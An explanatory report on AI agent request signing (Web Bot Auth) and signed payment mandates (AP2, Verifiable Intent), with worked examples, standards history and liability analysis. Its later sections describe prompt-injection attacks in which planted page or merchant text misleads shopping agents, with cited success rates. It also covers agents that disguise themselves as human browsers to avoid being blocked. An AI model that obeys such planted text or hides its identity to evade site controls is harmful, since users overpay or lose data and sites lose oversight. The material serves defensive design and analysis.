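An operating system or package manager can check the signature on somebody else's program before running it, but a website usually has no signature to check when a request arrives. It has to guess whether the visitor is a person with a browser, an AI agent shopping on someone's behalf, or a scraper copying pages in bulk. Web Bot Auth lets an agent operator sign each request with its own key. Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic to other companies' websites, proposed the scheme in May 2025, and the IETF is now developing it.

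### User-agent text and address lists

Browsers and other web programs send a line of text called User-Agent that names the program, such as a version of Chrome. An agent operator can put the agent's name there so that sites recognise it. But any program can send any text, just as any mail server can put any address in the From line. Even an honest operator may prefer to name the browser its agent runs in, so that pages display properly.

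An operator can also publish the internet addresses its agents use, much as a domain owner does with SPF. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the main Web Bot Auth draft, explains why such lists are unreliable. Many operators rent addresses from a cloud company that lists them as its own, so little connects the addresses to the operator using them. Buying a separate block takes money and expertise, and its addresses may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

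*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that only seven published stable user-agent text and IP address ranges. Six used user-agent text like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, which made them look like human visitors.

### One signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth uses HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard published in February 2024 for signing chosen parts of a web request. (HTTP is the protocol browsers and web servers use to exchange pages.) Suppose Ana asks an agent to find her a camera, and a fictional company, Helper, runs the agent and owns the domain `helper.example`.

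Helper first generates a key pair. It publishes the public key in a key directory, a file that every operator puts at the same path on its own domain:

```
https://helper.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
```

When the agent opens a product page at `shop.example`, it sends this request:

```
GET /cameras/x20 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://helper.example"
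Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
        "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796115600; expires=1796115660;
    keyid="(hash of the public key)";
    nonce="(random value)"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(signature):
```

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | names the domain where the shop can find Helper's keys |
| `"@method" "@authority" "@path"` | list the signed parts: the type of request, the site's name and the page |
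| `"signature-agent"` | adds Helper's domain to the signed parts, so nobody can substitute another |
| `created`, `expires` | limit the signature to one minute (both count seconds since 1970) |
| `keyid` | picks one key from the directory |
| `nonce` | lets the shop notice if someone sends the same request twice |
| `tag` | distinguishes Web Bot Auth from other uses of HTTP signatures |

The agent's software writes the signed parts out as lines of text and signs the result with Helper's private key:

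```
"@method": GET
"@authority": shop.example
"@path": /cameras/x20
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://helper.example"
"@signature-params": (everything after "sig1=" in Signature-Input)
```

The shop, or a network such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, then makes these checks:

1. It reads the three signature headers and confirms that the signature has the right tag and has not expired.
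2. It looks for a stored copy of Helper's key directory. If it has none, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file comes from `helper.example`.
3. It selects the key that matches `keyid`.
4. It writes out the same lines from the request it received and uses the key to test the signature.

If the signature is valid, the shop knows that someone with a key published by `helper.example` signed this request. It can then admit, slow down or block everything signed under that name. If the shop cannot reach the directory and has no stored copy, Meunier and Major advise it to treat the request as unverified rather than invalid.

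The shop must store each key together with the address it came from. Otherwise a criminal could send a request that names his own directory, so that the shop stores his key. He could then sign a second request with the same key but name `helper.example` in it. The shop would find the key already stored, accept the signature and blame Helper for whatever the criminal did. Helper could not stop this by changing its keys, because the shop would never fetch Helper's directory.

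#### Expiry, replay and stolen keys

Helper's request is stricter than the draft requires. An operator has to sign only the site's name, the `Signature-Agent` value and a few parameters, including the expiry time. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. If Helper signed only the minimum and allowed a full day, anyone who obtained the headers could pose as Helper and send other requests to the same shop until the signature expired. Because Helper also signs the method and path and sets a one-minute limit, that person could only fetch the same page again, and for less than a minute.

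Nonces would stop even that, but the draft does not require them. To check nonces, a shop with many servers would need all its servers to share a record of used values. Cloudflare does not check for repeats, so it suggests a signature lifetime of about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

The signature also does not cover the body of the request unless the operator adds a hash of the body, called a digest, and signs that too. This matters little when an agent fetches a page, because such a request normally has no body. But when an agent places an order, the body may contain the product and quantity, and a system that relays the order could change them without invalidating the signature.

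Under Web Bot Auth, Helper can revoke a stolen private key only by removing the matching public key from its directory. Each shop continues to accept signatures made with the stolen key until its stored copy of the directory expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example.

### Similarities to DKIM and gaps they share

Web Bot Auth relies on a key that a domain publishes, as DKIM does. *Towards an Agent-First Web*, a research proposal of June 2026 for a similar scheme, calls its signatures "analogous to DKIM signatures for email". The details differ in ways that affect fraud:

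| | DKIM | Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | in the DNS | in a file on the operator's web server |
| Content | normally covers the body | covers the body only if the operator adds a digest |
| Destination | does not cover the envelope recipient | covers at least the site's name |
| Expiry time | optional | required |

The attackers who re-sent Google's signed security alert could send it to anyone, but someone who captures Helper's signed request cannot use it at another shop, because the signature covers the domain `shop.example`.

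Neither scheme identifies the user or shows what the user allowed. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) points out that the signature does not even prove that an AI model is involved, because a simple script with access to the key can sign too.

A shop therefore cannot tell Helper's customers apart. If one of them uses the agent to test stolen passwords, the shop may have to block Helper altogether or put up with the abuse. Cloudflare's 5 November post, *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), raises this problem. Cloudflare's answer is a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a new coalition,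 whose members are unnamed, is taking agent identity to the IETF. The IETF group working on Web Bot Auth has excluded user authentication from its task.

Web Bot Auth also has no counterpart to a DMARC policy. Helper has no standard way to ask shops to refuse unsigned requests that carry its name, so a scraper can still write "Helper" in its user-agent text. Meunier and Major write that a site can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature, and they give sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently.

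### Progress on the standard and who signs

The IETF approved the working group on 23 October 2025. Its charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set deadlines of April 2026 for sending its technical specifications to the IETF's steering group for approval and August 2026 for sending a document on operating the system. The group missed both deadlines and adopted its first document, Meunier and Major's draft, only on 1 September 2026. Drafts normally go through many revisions before approval.

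Companies did not wait for the standard. Rijo lists three large operators that sign:

- OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent.
- Google signs some of the requests from its agent, calls this experimental, and advises sites to keep relying mainly on address checks.
- Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run their agents. It uses one key for the whole service and plans separate keys for customers.

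Cloudflare checks signatures across its network. Vercel, which hosts websites, and Shopify, which runs online shops, have added support. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports that HUMAN and DataDome, which sell bot detection, have too.

There appears to be no public figure for the share of agent traffic that is signed. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to its customers' sites is automated, but this includes search engines and scrapers as well as agents. The independent evidence suggests that few agents sign their requests. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, only ChatGPT's did. In January and February 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues tested six agents on their own websites for *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), and again only ChatGPT's sent signature headers. Both studies predate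 Google's published instructions for checking its signatures, so the number of agents that sign has probably grown since.

### Why an operator may prefer not to sign

A company authenticates its mail because Gmail may otherwise refuse it. An agent operator, by contrast, can have a reason not to sign its requests. An unsigned request from an ordinary browser looks like a customer's, so a shop has reason to accept it. Signing the request identifies the visitor as an agent, which lets a shop that doesn't want agents block it.

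Suppose an agent visits 100 shops. Forty of them block every agent they recognise, and their software detects one unsigned agent in ten. If the agent signs its requests, it gets into 60 shops. If it doesn't, only 4 of the 40 detect it, so it gets into 96. The operator gains from signing only if the other 60 shops offer signed agents something in return, such as fewer checks that a visitor is human, or start to refuse unsigned ones.

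Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent seven agents to their test site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The other six completed their tasks, including ChatGPT's agent, which signs its requests, so a signature does not always lead to a block.

Signing doesn't guarantee entry either. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, the signing agent was the only one of the six that never got past Turnstile, Cloudflare's check for human visitors. They suspect something in its headers caused the delay, but don't say it was the signature.

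Better detection of agents would make it riskier for operators not to sign. Wang and colleagues trained software on how the seven agents and 56 students typed, scrolled and moved the pointer. It distinguished the agents from the students almost perfectly, partly because the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. But on a type of task missing from its training, its accuracy score fell from nearly 1, the maximum, to between 0.63 and 0.80. It did much better when it also used technical details of the browser. Operators can respond by making their agents move more like people.

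### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to send user-agent text that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

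Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. It accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person and of refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to protect its own AI tools from competition and to "bombard" users with ads, Atkins (2026) reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. The EFF, the browser maker Mozilla and three other organisations supported Perplexity in a joint brief.

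On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if users had allowed the assistant into their accounts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) and other law firms' summaries, the main reason was that the user, not Perplexity, probably "accessed" Amazon's computers in the sense of the federal law. The judges also thought the ban would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and hold back a new technology, according to Retail Insight Network.

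The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to the evidence so far, and the case has gone back to the district court. For now, the decision weakens one legal threat against agents that work through the user's browser without identifying themselves. It may not protect an agent that runs on its operator's servers, because the operator's computers then connect to the shop.

Amazon's cloud business signs requests for other companies' agents, but Amazon also wants to be able to block agents from its store. If Perplexity had signed its agent's requests, Amazon could have blocked them more reliably than by checking user-agent text.

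### Who would decide which agents get in

Many website owners will let the network in front of their site decide which agents to admit. A few companies could then determine which agents can use much of the web. Cloudflare is the obvious candidate, since a count cited by Fayolle and colleagues put it on 22.7% of websites in May 2026. Cloudflare also co-wrote the Web Bot Auth drafts, sells tools for blocking agents or charging them for access, and requires operators to register their key directories before it treats their traffic as verified. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reported in June that Google, Shopify and browser makers were backing another Cloudflare protocol for deciding which agents to trust.

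The working group knew of this danger from the start. A *DRAFT Charter* required that the design create no new "choke points" for the identity of programs other than browsers. The approved version is looser and commits the group to taking care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". The group also promised to address effects on the web's openness in the operations document that was due in August.

The drafts' design addresses the objection. Under Meunier and Major's scheme, an operator needs no approval from a central authority and no earlier relationship with a site. It publishes a key at its own web address, and each site decides what to do with the requests. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a companion draft from Cloudflare and Amazon, describes how sites can find out about operators. Its registry is a plain list of web addresses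 that anyone can put on GitHub or a file server, and a site can keep its own list.

This answer is good for the protocol itself but weaker for how sites use it. If Ravi, the hobbyist with the choir program, wrote an agent, he could publish a key and send valid signatures the same day. But his domain would have no reputation with sites, just as a new developer's certificate has none with SmartScreen. A site could add him to its own list, but he would have to ask thousands of sites or register with the few networks that filter their traffic. The drafts do not prohibit such a network from blocking every agent it has not registered.

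## Signed mandates for purchases made by agents

A shop that receives a request signed under Web Bot Auth knows which operator sent it, but not whether a customer wanted the purchase. Before the shop hands over the goods and the customer's bank releases the money, both need to know which agent is ordering, for whom, what limits that person set, and whether the order falls within them. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) points out that shops, banks and card networks don't routinely exchange this information.

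Google and Mastercard want to use mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Version 0.2 followed on 28 April 2026 and, according to PPC Land, added support for payments that an agent makes while the user is away.

### Open and closed mandates in AP2

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may order, and the agent shows it to the shop. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card. It goes to the company that holds the user's card details (usually a digital wallet), the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network.

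Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate records the user's limits before the agent has found anything to buy, and a closed mandate covers one finished order. A user who is at the screen approves the closed mandates directly. A user who will be away signs open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key.

AP2 treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. It is designed on the assumption that preventing prompt injection, in which someone plants text that changes what an AI model does, is infeasible. The agent may therefore draft a mandate but can never access the user's key. A "trusted surface", an ordinary program without an AI model, shows the user the draft and obtains their consent.

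AP2 allows the signature that follows to be made in two ways. In one, the trusted surface signs with a key that belongs to a credential the user already holds, such as one issued by a bank. In the other, the agent operator signs with its own key and vouches that the user agreed. The second is easier to set up, but every shop and wallet has to decide which operators to trust, much as mail receivers had to with forwarders under ARC.

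The mandates also hide information that a recipient doesn't need. If a user approves ten shops, the signed text contains only a hash of each shop's entry combined with a random value. When the agent buys from one of the shops, it gives that shop its own entry and random value. The shop hashes the two together and finds the result in the signed text, without learning anything about the other nine.

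### Two concert tickets for at most $200

Ana wants two tickets for a concert and will pay at most $200 in total. The sale opens at 3 a.m., when she will be asleep, so she leaves the purchase to the agent that Helper runs. The agent drafts two open mandates, shown here in simplified form after Ana has approved them:

```
OPEN CHECKOUT MANDATE
    shop:       tickets.example
    items:      2 tickets, each either "floor" or "lower tier"
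    agent key:  (public key of Helper's agent)
    expires:    8 Dec 2026, 06:00
    signature:  (made with Ana's key)

OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE
    amount:     at most 200.00 USD
    payee:      tickets.example
    order:      (hash of the open checkout mandate)
    agent key:  (public key of Helper's agent)
    expires:    8 Dec 2026, 06:00
    signature:  (made with Ana's key)
```

The purchase then goes like this:

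1. The trusted surface in Ana's wallet app shows her both mandates. She approves them with her fingerprint, the app signs them, and she goes to bed.
2. At 3 a.m. the agent puts two floor tickets in a basket. They cost $92 each, and fees bring the total to $196. The shop signs the finished order.
3. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and signs both. Each contains a hash of the shop's signed order and a hash of the open mandate behind it.
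4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to Ana's wallet. The wallet verifies Ana's signature on the open one, takes the agent's public key from it, and uses that key to verify the closed one. It confirms that the closed mandate belongs to this open one, that $196 is within the limit and that the payee is on the list. It then issues a payment token for this order only.
5. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop. The shop verifies the two signatures in the same way, compares the hash with the order it signed, and confirms that the order contains exactly two of the listed tickets.
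6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and asks Ana's bank for the money.
7. The processor signs a receipt for the payment and the shop signs one for the order.

| Document | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Ana, or Helper on her behalf | shop |
| Open payment mandate | Ana, or Helper on her behalf | wallet, processor and sometimes the card network |
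| Finished order | shop | shop, by its hash |
| Closed checkout mandate | agent | shop |
| Closed payment mandate | agent | wallet, processor and sometimes the card network |

Because both closed mandates contain the hash of the same order, nobody can attach Ana's payment to a different basket. Her bank approves or declines the charge as it would any other. The processor can tell the bank that an agent was involved. The bank or the shop can insist on a further confirmation, but Ana would have to wake up to give it.

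### Verifiable Intent and the Trusted Agent Protocol

Mastercard developed *Verifiable Intent* with Google and published it in March 2026. The specification, still a draft at version 0.1, defines a chain of three signed layers. According to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, the bank that issued the card signs the first, which connects the customer's identity to the card and lasts about a year. The customer signs the second, which contains the limits, and the agent signs the third for a particular purchase. A draft submitted to the IETF lists limits much like AP2's, grouping approved shops and items separately from approved payees and amounts.

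The two schemes overlap, but their backers intend them to work together. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, says that AP2 defines how the parties communicate consent and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it afterwards. Because the bank signs the first layer, it has a starting point it can trust and can follow the chain from its own customer to the order.

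Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, is closer to Web Bot Auth and uses the same kind of request signature. The agent also indicates whether it is browsing or ready to pay, and it can add signed details that help the shop recognise the customer. Visa keeps a directory of approved agents. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, welcomes such schemes but says they show only that a card network has registered the agent. They don't by themselves give a shop legally recognised proof of who the agent's user is and what that user authorised.

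### Standards work and live use

On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) took over development of AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for common standards. Its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is writing the specifications for purchases. A new group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate tasks to agents and how services recognise those agents. FIDO gave no date for draft specifications. In September its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, said in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unresolved who is behind an agent's transaction and how to confirm it.

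Other bodies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents that pay by card. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their schemes compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single standard to win, because that probably won't happen.

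Agents are already making real purchases. Birch reports that in July Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe with more than 30 banks and merchants, and that Mastercard says all its European banks can now handle Agent Pay, Mastercard's own system. Meta told investors in October that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200.

These company announcements don't give the number of purchases or how many used a signed mandate. But agent shopping has evidently spread faster than the mandates meant to control it. When Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) did the research for *Beyond the Mandate*, published in August, they found no complete public deployment of AP2 and had to build one to test.

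### Stolen keys, loose limits and misled agents

#### A stolen agent key

A thief who copies only the agent's private key can't use it to buy anything, because the wallet and the shop also require an open mandate that names the matching public key. If he copies Ana's open mandates too, he can sign an order that passes every check, but only for two of the listed tickets, at this shop, for at most $200 and before 6 a.m. on 8 December.

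He could still profit from it. AP2 defines no limit on the delivery name or address, so the tickets could go to him unless the shop has its own safeguards. He could also try to buy twice. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the earlier order was rejected, but a thief would ignore that rule. The wallet and the processor may refuse the second order, though the specification doesn't explicitly require them to.

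The theft of Helper's own signing key would be much worse if Helper signs on behalf of its users. The thief could then write open mandates for any of those users, with whatever limits he liked.

#### Limits that are too loose

Suppose Ana had approved any two tickets at this shop for up to $1,000, and the agent bought two seats behind a pillar for $900. No check would catch this, because the wallet and the shop compare the order only with the limits she signed. Overly broad SPF records cause the same problem in email.

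Ana's only protection is to read the mandate before she approves it, and a dishonest shop can interfere with that too. In a case Aviv and colleagues worked through, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50. The shop claims in its catalogue that the order may need $80 of "headroom", the agent puts an $80 limit in the open mandate, and the user accepts the explanation. The shop then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid. Aviv and colleagues want the trusted surface to refuse any limit above the one the user stated, and to show clearly when a mandate does not restrict who gets the money.

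#### A page that misleads the agent

On its way to the ticket shop, the agent may read a fan site with hidden text written to influence it. Whether Ana's mandates help depends on what the text persuades the agent to do:

| What the misled agent tries to buy | Result |
|---|---|
| Two tickets from another shop | the list of shops and payees stops it |
| Four tickets | the shop's check of the quantity stops it |
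| Two tickets for $260 | the wallet's check of the amount stops it |
| Two floor tickets for $196, because the text falsely claims that the $120 lower-tier pair has sold out | passes every check |

In the last row, Ana pays $76 more than she needed to, and the records show nothing wrong with the purchase. AP2's designers accept this, arguing that even if an agent chooses badly, the limits keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded". The limits do cap how much money a user can lose, provided somebody filled them in, but the user could still lose the full $200 on tickets for the wrong night.

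#### An agent hired by another agent

Helper's agent might ask a specialist agent to find the tickets. If the specialist signs the order itself, the wallet and the shop reject it, because Ana's open mandates name a different key. This would be a false rejection if the specialist had found exactly what she wanted. According to AP2, the protocol could in principle support delegation from one agent to another, but the current version leaves it out.

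Helper's agent can get around this by signing the order that the specialist prepared. All the checks then pass, but the signed record names only Helper's agent, so if something goes wrong, the record doesn't show that the specialist was involved. Sharing the private key with the specialist would also work, but then nobody could tell the two agents apart.

### Tests with misleading shop text

Researchers have concentrated on misled agents, since an attacker who can mislead an agent doesn't need to forge a signature. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built an AP2 shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it ten times for outdoor basketball shoes, and it behaved well. They then hid an instruction in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, though this clearly contradicted the request in only six. In another ten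 trials, a malicious user tried to get other customers' data and succeeded twice. These results come from one task and one model, so they don't establish how common the problem is.

A larger study used Google's own sample code for AP2 0.2, unmodified, with the inexpensive models that the code specifies or their successor. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, let a dishonest merchant write the product descriptions and obtained these results:

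| What the shop's text made the agent do | Successful trials | Could signed limits stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another customer's payment method | 45 of 50 (90%) | no, because the lookup comes before any mandate |
| Put a wrong price or an extra item in the order | 28 of 50 (56%) | often |
| Choose the dearer of two products because of a false claim, for example about stock | 66 of 90 (73%) | only if the dearer product exceeds the limit |

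The first two rates come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the wording. In the first round, the same attacks succeeded in 32% and 14% of trials. The table therefore shows what a persistent attacker can achieve, not a typical one. The tests also used the sample agent meant for a user at the screen, so a real customer would have seen the order before approving it. Its developers had left the limits empty.

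Louck and colleagues tested two of AP2's limits on agents that buy while the user is away. They did not run such an agent, but applied the limits to orders that various models had produced in a related test. The list of approved payees blocked all 634 orders that sent the money elsewhere. A ceiling at the requested price blocked all 534 orders with an inflated price. Neither limit blocked any of the 597 orders in which the shop had added an unrequested item without changing the total. AP2's limit on items, which they did not apply, should catch an extra item that appears on its own line.

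The false claims were the hardest to stop, because they contain no instruction that a model could learn to refuse. They worked in 23% to 73% of trials on the seventeen Google models in the study, in 41% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in only 1% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A good model can evidently learn to doubt a shop's statement, but a shop or bank that receives a mandate can't tell which model the agent uses.

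Google's consumer assistant was vulnerable too. When it fetched a web page with a false claim about the cheaper product, it recommended the more expensive one in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. It never recommended the more expensive one when the page lacked the claim, or when the researchers pasted the claim into the chat.

As a defence, Louck and colleagues propose that software compare each order with the products and prices the agent saw. In their test, this check accepted all 68 orders that resulted from false claims, because each was for a real product at its displayed price. They therefore add a rule that asks the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products, and that rule flagged all 68. But under this rule a stated budget counts as permission to spend up to that amount, so it would not have woken Ana, whose $200 limit covered the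 floor tickets.

Aviv and colleagues looked beyond shop text and catalogued 48 threats to AP2. They rated eight of them high in at least one of five system designs, and demonstrated all eight on their test system. The catalogue includes the theft of a signing key, but that threat is not among the eight. One of the eight makes the other side appear not to support AP2, so the agent continues without AP2's protections. In another, a wallet company that serves many shops mixes up their records, and one shop obtains payment credentials meant for another. They rated the threats as if no defences were in place, so the ratings help a developer decide what to fix first but don't predict how often an attack will happen.

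### Who pays for a disputed purchase

AP2 leaves the card networks to decide who bears a loss, and its mandates and receipts are meant to serve as evidence. Existing law and card rules therefore still apply, though they were written for people who buy things themselves.

| What went wrong | Who usually bears the loss now | How a signed mandate affects the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger used Ana's card | the shop, or her bank if it had authenticated the buyer | the lack of a valid mandate supports Ana |
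| The tickets never came | the shop | the signed order shows what the shop promised |
| The agent went over Ana's limits | unsettled | the mandate shows the limits, and who should have refused the order |
| Somebody misled the agent, which stayed within the limits | probably Ana, unless the shop is to blame or gives a refund | the mandate supports the shop and the bank |

In the first row, US federal law limits a credit card holder's loss to $50, and the card networks' policies usually reduce that to zero. The bank refunds Ana and normally recovers the money from an online shop through a chargeback, a forced reversal of the payment. If the bank confirmed the buyer's identity through 3-D Secure, an extra check that often uses the bank's app, the bank usually bears the loss itself.

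The $50 limit covers only unauthorised use. Under the US rules for credit cards, use is unauthorised if the person had no actual, implied or apparent authority from the cardholder and the cardholder received no benefit. Under the rules for debit cards, which go further, if a customer gives someone else the means to use her account, that person's payments count as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. Legislators did not have software in mind, but a customer who set up an agent and approved its limits would find it hard to argue that it had no authority.

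She has other options, but they are weak in this example. Ana can complain that the shop deceived her if it planted the false claim, but if a fan site did, the shop has delivered what the agent ordered. Consumers in the European Union can return most online purchases within 14 days, but not tickets for an event on a fixed date. Her remaining option is a claim against Helper, but consumer software contracts commonly limit what the company has to pay.

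A mandate helps a shop when a customer orders something and later denies it. Today the shop has to rely on delivery records and internet addresses, but with a mandate it could show an approval signed with the customer's key. The card network would still decide the dispute, since AP2 does not require anyone to move the loss from the shop to the bank. A signed mandate would also strengthen a bank's case that the customer authorised a card payment, because under European Union law the bank's record of the payment is not necessarily enough to prove it.

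If the wallet let through a charge of $260, Ana's open mandate would prove that it should not have. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Mastercard to strengthen trust in agentic commerce* describes how Verifiable Intent could let the customer, shop, bank and network all consult one record to see whether the agent stayed within its authority. If somebody misled the agent into a purchase within Ana's limits, that record would count against her by showing that the agent did stay within its authority. She would have to prove the deception from other evidence, because the mandates and receipts don't contain the web page that the agent read.

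Her position is weaker still if Helper signed the open mandates for her. The signature proves only that Helper said she consented, and Helper may be the company she is complaining about. She may also struggle to obtain the records. The shop and the agent hold the checkout mandate, while the wallet, the processor and the agent hold the payment mandate. AP2 does not yet specify how long they must keep these records or how a customer can get a copy.

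## Would a signing requirement for agents repeat email's history?

Shops can still accept an agent's order without a signed mandate. If card networks or governments made signatures compulsory, enforcement would probably come faster than it did for DMARC, because the networks can decide who pays for fraud, and shops and agents can detect a refused payment within seconds. But several of email's failures would probably return. Legitimate intermediaries would have trouble with the checks, users would approve limits that are too broad, and some fraudulent orders would carry valid signatures.

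### Five systems compared

| | What the signature covers | Who can impose the rule | Who pays for a false rejection | How intermediaries fit in | How trust ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | the text and chosen headers (DKIM) | large mailbox providers; a government for its own domains | sender and reader | lists rewrite the From line; forwarded mail depends on DKIM | the owner removes its key; receivers mark down the domain |
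| Installed software | the program file | makers of operating systems | publisher and user | a store that rebuilds an app signs it with the store's key, so somebody has to register that copy | the issuer revokes the certificate, which can also stop honest programs |
| Packages | the file, or a statement of its origin | registries and package managers | maintainer, and developers who need the release | the build service signs for the maintainer | the registry removes the release; the maintainer cancels the permission to publish |
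| Web requests | the site's name and other chosen parts | websites and the networks that filter their traffic | the agent's user and operator; the shop, if it loses a sale | the signature names one operator, not the customers or agents behind it | the operator removes its key; sites block the operator |
| Agent payments | the user's limits, the order and the payment | card networks, banks and wallets | user and shop | AP2 does not yet support delegation from one agent to another | the mandate expires; a wallet or network stops accepting the agent |

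In every row, a false rejection mostly harms someone other than the party that sets the rule. Gmail loses almost nothing when it refuses a choir's rehearsal note. A card network loses slightly more, because it earns no fee on a refused purchase, but the user still doesn't get the goods and the shop loses the sale.

The card networks can enforce a rule differently from the other gatekeepers. Mailbox providers can only refuse mail, but a shop that takes cards has already agreed, through its payment company, to the networks' rules on who bears a loss.

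### Liability and quick feedback

The networks used those rules to spread chip cards in the United States. Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally bore the loss when a criminal copied its magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop. After that date, the shop bore the loss if the genuine card had a chip and the shop's terminal could not read it. A shop could still keep its old terminal if it was willing to pay for the fraud.

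A network could do the same for agents. The shop would bear the loss from a fraudulent agent order that lacked a valid mandate, and the customer's bank would bear it if the shop had verified one. Online shops already have this arrangement under 3-D Secure. The rule would also give operators a reason to sign, which they often lack under Web Bot Auth, because shops would prefer orders that came with protection against fraud losses.

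The chip deadline caused problems that an agent rule might also cause. Criminals moved to online purchases, where no terminal reads the chip. Petrol stations, whose pumps were expensive to replace, got extensions until 2021. Some shops bought chip terminals, waited months for certification, and paid for fraud in the meantime. In 2016 Visa gave them some relief by stopping banks from passing on counterfeit losses under $25.

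Payments also produce better feedback than email. When a wallet refuses an order, the agent gets an error and the shop sees an unfinished sale, so either can report the fault that day. A company whose invoices go to spam may not find out for weeks. But quick feedback doesn't always help the user. If Ana's wallet wrongly refuses her order at 3 a.m., the tickets may be gone when she wakes up. A shop that blocks an agent at its first page request won't know it turned away a buyer. Nobody gets an error when a check is too lenient, as with over-broad SPF records.

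### Chains of agents and careless consent

DMARC caused problems for mailing lists because its checks had no way to account for a legitimate handler between author and reader. Chains of agents create a similar problem. Suppose Ana's agent asks a second agent to plan a weekend, and the second asks a third to book the hotel. The hotel needs to know that the third agent's authority comes from Ana and that nobody expanded it along the way. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, reports that there is no standard format for such a chain. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and industry guidelines it cites, this gap blocks adoption by companies.

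*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) suggests that each agent restate, in a fixed format, the limits it received. If a project manager's agent asks an accounting agent for financial data, the accounting agent would first reply with something like "read-only access to the 2025 transactions, amounts and vendor names". The user or the first agent would approve this, and the software would log it. The method resembles DKIM2, in which each handler signs for what it changed. It has the same weakness, since the first agent has to rely on the second to keep to the limits.

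Chains also make it easier to spend one permission twice. If two agents hold Ana's $200 mandate and each submits a $196 order at the same moment, both orders will appear to be within the limit if the wallet checks them separately. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that would reserve the money by subtracting $196 from the remaining $200 in one indivisible step, and then issue a credential that works only once. The second order would fail because only $4 would be left.

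Consent is harder to repair with software. South and colleagues expect AI models to turn plain instructions into formal limits for the user to review, but they warn that users may miss subtle errors, especially in long permissions. Asking users more often makes this worse, because they start to approve everything. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* compares this to an attack in which criminals send repeated login requests until the victim taps "approve".

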